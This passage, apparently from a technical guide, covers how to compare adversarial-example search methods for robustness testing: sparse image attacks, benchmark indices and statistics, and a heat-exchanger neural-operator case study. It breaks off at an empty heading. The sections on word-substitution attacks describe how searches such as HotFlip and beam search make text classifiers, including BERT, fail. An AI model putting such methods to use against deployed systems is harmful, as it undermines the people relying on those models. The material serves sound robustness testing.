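The scores accumulate changes across steps that projection would erase. Suppose the chosen pixel's score stays at 0.60, while another pixel's score starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.04 per step. After three steps the second score is 0.62 and the search switches pixels. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps in a row and the model still gives the correct output, the method draws new random scores. One version of Sparse-PGD updates p only at the chosen pixels, while the other updates p everywhere so that a pixel already has a useful value when the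 search first chooses it.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the smallest number of changed values instead. They replace the count, which has no useful derivative, with the smooth approximation

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

and set σ to 0.001. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and no change adds nothing. The search minimises the sum, divided by the number of inputs, plus a loss that is zero once the model fails.

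The approximation alone tends to leave tiny changes almost everywhere, so after each step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the candidate is misclassified and falls while it isn't. Without these resets, the median number of changed values on one robust CIFAR-10 network rose from 32 to 3,070 out of 3,072.

### Random search against gradients

Zhong and Liu compared these approaches on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 20 changed pixels and up to 10,000 iterations per search. The table gives the robust accuracy after each search, so a lower figure means a more effective search. For Sparse-PGD, it gives the result of the more effective version on each network. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

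| Network's training | PGD with projection | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against max-norm changes | 25.2% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Against L2 changes | 17.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Against L1 changes | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% |

The last network appears robust when tested only with gradient methods. Random search found adversarial inputs for at least half of the images that the better version of Sparse-PGD had failed on, even though its iterations need no backward pass. Zhong and Liu attribute the gap to gradient masking, which they trace to the shape of the feasible set, because projection often moves the search in a different direction from the gradient. The training probably contributed to the masking too, as it does when a network learns only from single-step adversarial inputs.

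Sparse-RS does worse when there are many pixels to choose from. On an ordinary traffic-sign network with 224 by 224 pixel images and a limit of 600 changed pixels, it reduced robust accuracy only to 18.0%, while Sparse-PGD reduced it to 0.3%. Zhong and Liu found that the performance of Sparse-RS also falls sharply with fewer than about 100 iterations.

Cinà and colleagues added σ-zero to the comparison and matched the computation more carefully. Each gradient method had up to 5,000 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, and Sparse-RS had up to 10,000 forward passes. The limits here are on the number of colour values changed, so 24 changes can affect as few as eight pixels. The success rates include images that the network misclassified without any change.

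| Network | Limit | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better version | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training | 24 | 99.9% | 83.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against max-norm changes | 24 | 82.9% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| The same CIFAR-10 network | 50 | 94.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 changes | 24 | 38.4% | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 100 | 94.2% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
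| ImageNet, trained against max-norm changes | 100 | 48.8% | 66.2% | 77.3% |

Random search does about as well as the best gradient method on small images with few changes, but falls well behind on ImageNet. The comparison also depends on the number of queries. On the CIFAR-10 network in the second row, σ-zero led Sparse-RS by 77.1% to 72.5% when the gradient methods had 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS had 2,000, but Sparse-RS overtook it with five times as many.

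None of the 18 networks in this study was trained against L0-limited changes, unlike the last network in Zhong and Liu's table, so the results don't show whether σ-zero would escape the masking that misled Sparse-PGD there. A tester should run σ-zero first, then Sparse-RS on the images where it fails. Neither method keeps a population, and neither comparison includes a genetic algorithm or DE, so the comparisons don't show whether a population would help with sparse image changes.

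### How a search swaps words

An attack on a text classifier, such as one that labels reviews as positive or negative, chooses which words to replace and what to replace them with. If each of a text's W words has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 words with ten substitutes each. Words cannot be varied by small amounts, so the choice of substitute is discrete, like the choice of which words to replace.

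A gradient can still rank the options. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to those numbers. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and others published in 2017, uses this to predict the effect of each swap. For replacing word a with word b, the prediction is

(embedding of b − embedding of a) · gradient

Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), the gradient there is (−2, 1), and the permitted substitutes are "fine" at (0.4, 0.6) and "decent" at (0.7, 0.9). The predicted gains are 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 for "fine" and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for "decent". One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all 200 possible swaps in the 20-word text, while testing them all would take 200 forward passes. The prediction may be wrong because embeddings can be far apart, so it makes sense to test the top few swaps on the model.

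Output-only methods test the swaps directly. Greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best swap and repeats. Beam search keeps the best b texts at each stage instead of one. A faster method ranks the words once by importance, then replaces each in that order with its best substitute. Importance can be measured by deleting each word and seeing how much the output changes.

The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and others for text keeps 60 altered versions. In each generation it combines pairs of texts word by word, then picks a random word in each child and replaces it with the best available substitute. In the particle swarm method of Zang and others, each text picks up words from its own best earlier version and from the best version in the whole population. The method has no velocity in the usual sense, because a word can't move part of the way toward another word.

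If each word in the 20-word text can change only once, ranking takes at most about 220 queries and greedy search takes at most about 2,100. Twenty generations of the genetic algorithm take about 12,000 queries, and 20 rounds of the swarm take up to 240,000.

### A benchmark that changed only the search

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared these output-only methods, giving each the same permitted substitutes. The substitutes came from neighbours in the GloVe embedding or from the word databases HowNet and WordNet, and each source had fixed rules on grammar and similarity of meaning. They tested BERT, a transformer from 2018, and an older recurrent network on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

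The table shows the results for BERT with substitutes from WordNet and no limit on queries beyond each method's own settings. The query counts are averages over successful searches.

| Search | Short film reviews: success | Queries | Yelp reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Words ranked by size of gradient | 53.4% | 24 | 53.7% | 94 |
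| Words ranked by deletion | 54.0% | 40 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Greedy | 59.4% | 69 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 65.8% | 303 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic algorithm | 65.6% | 1,063 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 65.4% | 2,078 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Across 15 combinations of model, data set and substitutes, the genetic algorithm beat beam search of width 8 only once, and it used more queries in 11. The swarm's average success rate was 1.2% higher than beam search's, but the swarm used 6.3 times as many queries, even excluding one combination with an extreme ratio. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts and ranking for long ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or the swarm for long texts as well.

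The swarm's gain was larger than average on long reviews. In the benchmark's strongest result for population-based search, it beat beam search by 7.6 percentage points on Yelp with WordNet substitutes, using three times as many queries. Doubling the beam width from four to eight had added only 1.4 points, so an even wider beam might not have closed the gap.

Yoo and colleagues' ranking of words by gradient size did no better than a random order in the table. The ranking ignores the permitted substitutes, so it can place a word high even if none of its substitutes lies in a useful direction. HotFlip's prediction takes the direction into account, so this result isn't a test of HotFlip.

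The source of substitute words mattered more than the search method. In attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, the weakest search succeeded on 72.3% of reviews with substitutes from HowNet, while the strongest search succeeded on 47.2% with substitutes from GloVe. A paper that combines a mediocre search with looser substitution rules can therefore report a large improvement and attribute it to the search.

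Yoo and colleagues identify papers that compared search methods under different constraints. TextFooler, a ranking method, filtered its altered texts with a model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, while the genetic algorithm it was compared with used a language model. A paper on a sampling method claimed to beat the same genetic algorithm but dropped the rules that preserve a text's meaning. Either method may search better than the genetic algorithm, but these comparisons can't show that because the constraints also differed.

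### When choosing one change at a time is enough

Greedy search over which pixels or words to change works well if the changes affect the loss almost independently. Suppose changes A, B and C raise the loss by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gains add up. With a limit of two changes, greedy search picks A and B, which is the best pair.

Now suppose that A and B raise the loss by 0.1 each but by 1.0 together, while C raises it by 0.3 alone and by 0.4 with either of the others. Greedy search picks C first and ends at 0.4. Ranking the changes once, by the gradient at the original input, leads to the same result. Beam search with a width of three keeps A, B and C after the first stage and then finds the pair A and B. A genetic algorithm can find this pair by crossing a text that contains A with one that contains B, but only if selection hasn't discarded those texts in favour of ones that contain C.

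Greedy search has a guarantee for a large class of cases between these two. A gain is submodular if no change adds more when other changes are already in place than it would without them. If the gain is submodular and no change lowers it, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best gain possible with k changes. Yoo and colleagues suggest that word substitution in transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy and beam search did so well. The pair worth 1.0 violates submodularity, because B adds 0.9 when A is in place and only 0.1 without it.

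Robust image networks may be further from this condition. CornerSearch, an older method by Croce and Hein, tests single-pixel changes with extreme colours, then samples combinations, favouring the pixels that had the most effect on their own. Zhong and Liu compared it with Sparse-RS, which evaluates whole sets of pixels. On their network trained against max-norm changes, with 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 26.7% under CornerSearch and 6.1% under Sparse-RS. Interactions between pixels are a plausible reason for the gap, though the two methods differ in other ways.

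A tester can check for interactions after a greedy search by replacing one chosen change at a time with every permitted alternative. Even if no replacement helps much, a better set that differs in two or more places can still exist. If several replacements help, the search needs a wider beam, random swaps or a population. With few inputs, the tester can skip this check and try every set. For example, choosing three of 20 sensor readings gives only 1,140 sets, few enough to run a short gradient search over the values in each one.

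## Comparing two optimisers fairly

Papers that introduce an optimiser usually compare it with older ones, and the new one usually performs better. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that these comparisons use different models, code, settings and numbers of queries, so they can favour one method and can't be combined into a ranking.

### Two questions, two designs

"Which optimiser finds the worst case?" and "Which is stronger with outputs only?" need different experiments.

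For the first question, every optimiser should use everything the tester has, including gradients, restarts and good candidates from earlier searches, because the aim is to learn how badly the model can fail.

For the second question, no optimiser may use a backward pass, so PGD has to estimate its gradients. With finite differences, a limit of 10,000 queries allows only three steps on an image with 3,072 values. An evolution strategy with 50 samples per estimate allows 200 steps. The result may therefore depend more on the estimator than on PGD.

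An experiment that mixes the two designs is easy to misread. If PGD with true gradients beats DE, a tester without access to gradients still doesn't know which method to use. PGD with true gradients may also find worse cases than DE even when DE beats PGD with estimated gradients.

### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs, the feasible set and the validator, and use the same ones for every optimiser. Otherwise easier inputs or looser rules could explain the result. Leave out inputs that the model already gets wrong, because every optimiser "succeeds" on those without searching.
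2. Give every optimiser the same objective, or run every optimiser with every objective. Two optimisers and two objectives make four runs, which show whether the optimiser or the objective made the difference.
3. State what each optimiser can use: gradients, probabilities or only labels, and any other model trained for the same task.
4. Count forward passes and backward passes separately, and record the wall-clock time. Each of these can give a different winner.
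5. Tune every optimiser with the same effort, on inputs that are not part of the test. A tuned method will often beat an untuned one even if it is no better.
6. Add random sampling and a local search with restarts, each with the same query limit. These baselines show how much the optimiser itself adds.
7. Where it is affordable, get the exact answer from a verifier or by trying every combination. Without it, two optimisers that miss the same adversarial inputs look equally good.
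8. Repeat the searches with several random seeds, so that luck in one run doesn't decide the result.
9. Save the result for every input, not just the averages. The paired test described below needs them.

AttackBench, a public benchmark of gradient methods, automates part of this comparison. It wraps the model in a counter that records every forward and backward pass and saves the best candidate. Once a search has used up its queries, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the search can't make further progress. The optimiser's code doesn't need to change. The benchmark also stores a hash of each image, a short fingerprint of its data, so others can check whether two results belong to the same image.

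The benchmark's results show why objectives and settings need care. Cinà and colleagues tested two implementations of APGD on ImageNet with the max norm. On an index where 100% means no tested method did better on any image, one scored 97% and the other 39.1%. The difference they report is that the first used the DLR loss and the second used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, a third implementation scored 26%, while the original scored 90.9%. The third made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could try smaller budgets. Someone who compared a new optimiser with either weak version could have reported a large improvement that came entirely from a default setting.

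Tuning on the test inputs also inflates results. Suppose someone tries 20 settings on 100 inputs, and every setting has a true success rate of 50%. If the 20 results are independent, the best will show a success rate of about 59% by luck. In practice, the effect is smaller because the settings share the same inputs, but it still favours whichever optimiser was tried with more settings.

The gradient search should pass the reach check and the other tests for a failed search before the comparison starts, and the population-based search should have enough generations to converge.

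### Counting the cost

A PGD search with ten restarts of 100 steps makes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. If each pass counts as one query, DE with 2,000 forward passes uses the same number of queries. But if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, DE finishes in two thirds of the time and would need 3,000 forward passes to match PGD's computing time. Reporting forward and backward passes separately lets readers choose how to weight them.

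Two optimisers run for the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation, because even implementations of the same method can differ in how many passes they make per iteration. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner method that compute the gradients of two class scores separately, using two backward passes per step when one would be enough.

Ranking optimisers by query count can also give a different order from ranking them by time. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, APGD scored 92.9% on the AttackBench index, as did DDN, a gradient method that looks for the smallest adversarial change. APGD used 1,530 queries and DDN 1,996, but APGD took 709 seconds and DDN only 278. A tester who pays for each query would prefer APGD, while one with their own graphics processor would prefer DDN.

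*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a guide to measuring the performance of numerical optimisers, recommends counting evaluations because wall-clock time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. It adds that readers can adjust the counts if an optimiser's own calculations take up most of the time, as can happen with full-matrix CMA-ES. Parallel computation needs a similar adjustment, so a comparison should also report the batch size. A graphics processor can evaluate 50 DE candidates in one batch, while the 100 steps of a PGD run must be done in sequence, although several restarts can run in parallel.

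Constraint checks take compute too. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes a test suite that adds them to the count of objective evaluations. For the loan data, a check takes a few multiplications and hardly matters. If the check or the objective requires running a numerical solver, as in Sun's experiments, solver runs should be reported in a separate column.

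### Success against cost

A single success rate applies only to one query limit. Suppose two optimisers, A and B, search for adversarial inputs on the same 100 inputs:

| Queries allowed per input | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 64 | 54 |

B is better for a quick test and A for a thorough one, so a paper that reported only the first or the last row would be accurate but misleading. Plotting the whole curve requires no extra searches, because one run of 10,000 queries also shows which inputs the optimiser had broken after 100 and after 1,000.

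Hansen and colleagues prefer to fix a target and measure how many evaluations each optimiser needs to reach it, because a result such as "A is ten times faster" has a clear meaning. If the number of evaluations is fixed instead, one optimiser may reach twice the loss of the other, but nobody knows how much harder it is to double the loss. In a search for adversarial inputs, the obvious target is the point where the model fails.

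Researchers in evolutionary computation combine speed and reliability in the expected running time:

expected running time = total evaluations in all runs / number of successful runs

Expected running time estimates how many queries it takes to get one success if the tester restarts the optimiser after every failure. Suppose each of two optimisers makes ten runs on one input, with at most 1,000 queries per run. The first succeeds eight times, after 200 queries each time, so its expected running time is (8 × 200 + 2 × 1,000) / 8 = 450 queries. The second succeeds five times, after 60 queries each time, which gives (5 × 60 + 5 × 1,000) / 5 = 1,060 queries. Counting only successful runs would make the second optimiser look more than three times as fast as the first, although by expected running time it is less than half as fast.

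Many papers report only the median query count for successful searches. In Meunier and colleagues' comparison on Inception-v3, random search had the lowest median because the median left out the 61.8% of images on which it failed. If each failed search used its full 10,000 queries, the failures alone add 16,200 queries per success. They add about 280 for the (1+1) strategy with Cauchy noise and about 80 for full CMA-ES. The median for CMA-ES was four times that of the Cauchy strategy, but its lower failure rate offsets much or all of that difference.

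The measure has weaknesses:

- It depends on when failed runs stop. If the two failures of the first optimiser had run to 10,000 queries, its expected running time would be 2,700 instead of 450.
- If no run succeeds, the expected running time is undefined.
- With few runs it is unreliable. Hansen and colleagues note that even four successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from none.

Researchers disagree about whether to pool results from different problems. Hansen and colleagues treat variants of the same test function as repetitions, assuming they are about equally hard. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) calls this very questionable, because the variants can have completely different landscapes, and recommends at least five to ten runs on each. The objection is even stronger for adversarial inputs. One image may lie close to a decision boundary,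 while another may have no adversarial input within the budget, so no number of restarts will succeed. Testers should therefore compute the expected running time separately for each input and use the curve of success against computation to summarise many inputs.

Random sampling can also set a target when the model never fails. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) counts a run as successful once it beats the best value that 1,000 random samples would find on average. An optimiser that needs 1,000 evaluations to reach this target is no better than random sampling.

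### A paired test on 100 inputs

After 10,000 queries per input, the results of A and B in the example above break down as follows:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 50 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 32 |

A succeeds on 64 inputs and B on 54. Both succeed or both fail on 82 inputs, which give no evidence about which is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the other 18, where A alone succeeds on 14 and B alone on 4. If the optimisers were equally good, each of these 18 would be equally likely to be a success for A alone or for B alone, like a coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048/262,144, or 0.0154. Doubling it to allow for a difference in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.03.

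An unpaired test comparing 64 out of 100 with 54 out of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.15, because it would treat the two rates as if they came from different inputs, some of which might be harder. Pairing doesn't always help this much. If A alone had succeeded on 24 inputs and B alone on 14, the difference would still be ten inputs, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

Treating five seeds on 100 inputs as 500 independent pairs can make this test's p-value too small, because the same input tends to be easy or hard in every run. The tester can instead count an input as a success if any of its five runs succeeds, and count all five runs toward each optimiser's budget. Comparing many optimisers also produces false positives. Seven optimisers form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would have a p-value below 0.05 on average. The result applies only to the model,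 budget and tuning tested.

The most useful number for judging the model's robustness is the 68 inputs that A or B breaks. If the model originally handled all 100 correctly, it is robust on at most 32% of them. A alone would have given an upper bound of 36%, and B alone 46%. B broke fewer inputs than A overall, but it broke four that A did not.

Finding the union also takes as many queries as both searches together. To see whether B is worth keeping, the tester should give B's queries to A instead. If A then breaks 65 inputs, B was the better use of those queries, but if A breaks 70, more restarts of A would have been better.

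### AutoAttack combines different searches

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, turns this union into a standard test. It consists of four methods with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a specific wrong class, one run for each of nine classes
- FAB, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

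An input counts as broken if any of the four methods breaks it. The first three follow gradients, while Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks under each method and under all four together. One network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a defence that also appears in the earlier table of repaired tests. Two others use defences by Pang and others and by Wang and Zhang.

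| Network | No search | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, largest outputs only | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Pang and others | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
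| Digits, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Square Attack is clearly the weakest method on the first network, and a tester who could run only one method would drop it. On the second network, it breaks far more images than any gradient method, and FAB breaks none. Square Attack also gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four methods, or tied for the lowest, on all nine digit networks that Croce and Hein tested. Testers can't know in advance which kind of network they have, so it makes sense to run both kinds of search.

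Targeted APGD was the most reliable single method. Its robust accuracy was never more than 12 percentage points above that of the best method, while the worst gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein also report that targeted APGD beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted version had nine runs and the untargeted one had five random starts, so part of the gain may come from the extra runs. Four more restarts probably don't explain the largest gains, which were about 12 points.

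Researchers still use AutoAttack as a standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran it on 1,024 images per model. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, and a defence with an unusual component still needs a search adapted to that component. CAA applies AutoAttack's approach to tabular data.

### AttackBench and its optimality index

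AutoAttack gives a robust accuracy at one budget. AttackBench instead compares methods over all budgets, by the size of the smallest change that each one finds. It first builds the attack frontier, which takes for each input the smallest successful change that any method in the benchmark has found. It then plots robust accuracy against the budget, once for the method and once for the frontier, and compares the areas under the two curves:

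index = (a·ε₀ − area of the method) / (a·ε₀ − area of the frontier)

Here a is the accuracy on unchanged inputs, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. The product a·ε₀ is the area for a method that never succeeds within ε₀. Such a method therefore scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every input scores 1.

Suppose the model gets all four test inputs right, so a is 1. The smallest changes on the frontier are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, while the method finds changes of 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. The end point is 4. Because a is 1, the area under each curve equals the average change, which is 1.5 for the frontier and 2.0 for the method. The index is (4 − 2.0) / (4 − 1.5) = 0.8.

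The end point strongly affects the index. If we add a fifth input for which both the frontier and the method need a change of 40, the averages become 9.2 and 9.6, and the index becomes (40 − 9.6) / (40 − 9.2) = 0.99. The method is no better on the first four inputs, but one very robust input has brought the index close to 1. A tester should therefore look at the curves or the individual distances as well as the index.

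The index also depends on which methods form the frontier. If someone adds a method that lowers the frontier's area from 1.5 to 1.0 in the four-input example, without moving the end point, the index of an unchanged method falls from 0.8 to 0.67. AttackBench's pool has only gradient methods, so a score close to 1 means that a method is close to the best of these. They could all have missed much smaller changes to the input for the same reason. One of the benchmark's five CIFAR-10 networks uses the defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, on which Square Attack beat AutoAttack's gradient methods. The frontier for that network may therefore be too high.

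Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 methods, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. Methods built for a fixed perturbation budget had to split these queries among searches at several budgets. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% for σ-zero with the L0 norm, 93.2% for PDPGD with L1, 92.9% for DDN with L2 and 97.6% for targeted APGD with the max norm. No method reached 100% for any norm, which they take as another reason to combine methods.

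A frontier is a standard for comparison, and using it as a single optimiser would require running every search in the pool. Hansen and colleagues built something similar from the results of a 2009 competition by taking the fastest optimiser for each problem and target. This composite was about two to three times as fast as the best real entries.

### Dividing a query budget between methods

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ask how to get close to the frontier with a limited number of queries. Their pool has seven gradient methods that look for the smallest change, with extra runs from random starts or towards specific wrong classes. One of the seven is a new version of APGD that adjusts the budget during the search.

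The procedure divides the queries greedily. At each stage, it compares the options for giving any method more queries and picks the one that raises the index most per added query. Suppose 200 more queries for one method would raise the index by 0.010, and 600 more for another would raise it by 0.015. The first option gains 0.00005 per query and the second 0.000025, so the first method gets its 200 queries. With the max norm and 4,000 queries in total, the procedure gave 2,400 to the new APGD with the DLR loss, 800 to the same method with cross-entropy and 800 to FMN.

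Scionis and colleagues chose these divisions on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, which follows the rule about separate tuning. The average index never differed between the two groups by more than 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the number of test networks, out of 13, on which the combination with 12,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | By the index | By robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget |
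|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| Max norm | 10 | 5 |

The last column is the more neutral comparison, because the index measures the distance to a frontier built from the same pool as the combinations. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by joining results at ten budgets with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below the line between two points, the reconstruction makes AutoAttack look weaker. With the max norm, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 percentage points lower on average, so AutoAttack was slightly stronger there.

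The query counts were also unequal. At its usual perturbation budget, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries, depending on the network and the norm, which is well below 12,000. The L2 result is least affected by this difference, because the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's robust accuracy on all 13 networks even with 4,000 queries. To produce a whole curve, though, AutoAttack has to run again at every perturbation budget, while a search for the smallest change covers all of them at once.

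Most of the index values lie between 97% and 100%, which makes differences hard to judge. Hansen and colleagues warn against measures whose typical values range only from 0.98 to 1.0. Very robust inputs may be part of the cause, as in the example with the fifth input.

The ranking of networks also changes with the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for AutoAttack, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places with the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two with the max norm. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and another 58.9%, but the second was ahead at larger budgets. A comparison of optimisers can reverse in the same way, so the tester should repeat it at several budgets.

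Scionis and colleagues suggest saving queries by rejecting a new network early. If its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older network's curve after 12,000, it will also be lower at 12,000, because more queries can only lower it further. This doesn't prove that the new network is less robust, because both curves are only upper limits, and a better search might lower the older network's curve much more. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that a pool of gradient methods can't fairly test defences that mask their gradients, and that the pool could include output-only methods.

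### Comparisons with outputs only

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that don't need the target model's gradients. It includes 29 methods that query the target, using either its scores or only its labels, and 30 transfer methods, which search on another model (the surrogate) and try the result on the target. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the query methods, they report the success rate and the average and median number of queries.

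In the benchmark, MCG was the strongest method that used scores, and CISA was the strongest that used only labels. Both get help from a surrogate model. Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best method that estimates gradients from queries alone. Because Square Attack has no surrogate, comparing it with MCG doesn't show which is the better search procedure. A tester who can't train a surrogate should leave out MCG and CISA. The benchmark groups the score-based methods into random search, gradient estimation and combinations with a surrogate, so its summary doesn't show how well population-based search performs as a family.

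Zheng and colleagues measure how hard a network is to attack by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. If the average includes failed searches, this ratio equals the expected running time. If it includes only successful ones, the ratio omits the queries used in failed searches. By this measure, two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder for most methods to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so a ranking of optimisers on one old network may not hold on newer ones.

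Zheng and colleagues tested whether the choice of images affects the results by drawing five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class. Success rates and average query counts hardly changed between sets. Individual images varied far more. No method succeeded on some images, and others took a very large number of queries.

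## A published comparison checked step by step: heat-exchanger models

Engineers use neural operators in digital twins, which are live computer models that predict conditions in a plant from sensor readings. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), Roy, Chakraborty and Alam propose a defence for neural operators, building on a heat-exchanger study they published with two colleagues in March 2026. In that study, DE found far more adversarial inputs than PGD on two of four models, and the team attributed the gap to poor gradients. The published figures are detailed enough to test that explanation.

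### The models and the searches

Each model receives 102 numbers: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux through the wall at 100 positions. It returns the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers. On 310 test simulations the models had average errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. They differ in design:

- MIMONet joins its encodings of the inputs and of the position in space, and passes them through one network.
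- NOMAD multiplies the two encodings and then decodes the result.
- S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat-flux values in order with a recurrent network.
- POD-DeepONet predicts the weights of 32 fixed patterns for each output field.

The optimiser may replace at most k of the 102 inputs, with k set to 1, 3, 5 or 10. Each new value must lie within one standard deviation of the training mean, or between −1 and 1 in standardised units. For the inlet velocity, this range is 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second. A search succeeds if the L2 norm of the difference between the output and the clean prediction is more than 30% of the L2 norm of the clean prediction.

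DE encodes a candidate as k positions and k values, much as the one-pixel search does. It uses 40k candidates for up to 150 generations and builds each new candidate from the best one so far. Although this search is called "gradient-free", it then refines the values for up to 50 iterations with L-BFGS-B, a local optimiser that follows derivatives, or estimates of them, within fixed ranges. PGD takes 100 steps of size 0.01, with random restarts.

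The table gives the results of both searches. The last column shows the mean output change for a baseline of 50 random changes per input.

| Model | k | PGD success | DE success | Mean change, PGD | Mean change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1 | 0% | 12% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
| MIMONet | 3 | 10% | 16% | 22.2% | 11.6% |
| MIMONet | 5 | 10% | 30% | 23.9% | 14.1% |
| MIMONet | 10 | 36% | 36% | 28.8% | 17.6% |
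| NOMAD | 1 | 16% | 12% | 22.4% | 6.2% |
| NOMAD | 3 | 30% | 22% | 26.5% | 12.0% |
| NOMAD | 5 | 44% | 50% | 30.0% | 14.7% |
| NOMAD | 10 | 82% | 66% | 37.9% | 19.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1 | 6% | 34% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| POD-DeepONet | 3 | 0% | 34% | 1.8% | 11.5% |
| POD-DeepONet | 5 | 6% | 34% | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| POD-DeepONet | 10 | 6% | 34% | 6.1% | 18.1% |
| S-DeepONet | 1 | 8% | 26% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
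| S-DeepONet | 3 | 6% | 94% | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 5 | 22% | 100% | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| S-DeepONet | 10 | 44% | 100% | 30.0% | 22.9% |

The team concludes that DE outperforms PGD on models with "gradient pathologies". They say that POD-DeepONet's fixed patterns leave its gradients nearly flat, while NOMAD's multiplication gives PGD a smooth surface to climb. The checks below are independent calculations from the study's published numbers, so rounding makes some of them approximate.

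### What each search could spend

DE can use up to 40 × k × 150 forward passes before the final refinement, which is 6,000 at k = 1 and 60,000 at k = 10. One PGD run makes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, or 200 queries. DE's limit is therefore 30 times the size of one PGD run at k = 1 and 300 times at k = 10.

DE took about two minutes per search, ranging from 30 seconds at k = 1 to five minutes at k = 10. PGD took 3.7 to 4.7 seconds on three of the models and about 52 seconds on S-DeepONet, where a software problem with the recurrent layer slowed it down. The team calls the running times comparable, but at least 25 PGD runs on any one of the three faster models would fit in two minutes.

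The team attributes the time needed to compute gradients to the 15,908 outputs, but a search needs only one backward pass per step, however many outputs there are. They report that a single gradient step takes 50 milliseconds, so 100 steps take five seconds. The recorded times therefore seem to allow only one run, although the team mentions restarts.

On S-DeepONet, finite differences would have been faster than the backward pass. Estimating the gradient for 102 inputs takes 103 forward passes of 2.1 milliseconds each, or 0.22 seconds in total, compared with about 0.52 seconds for each PGD step.

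### How far PGD could move

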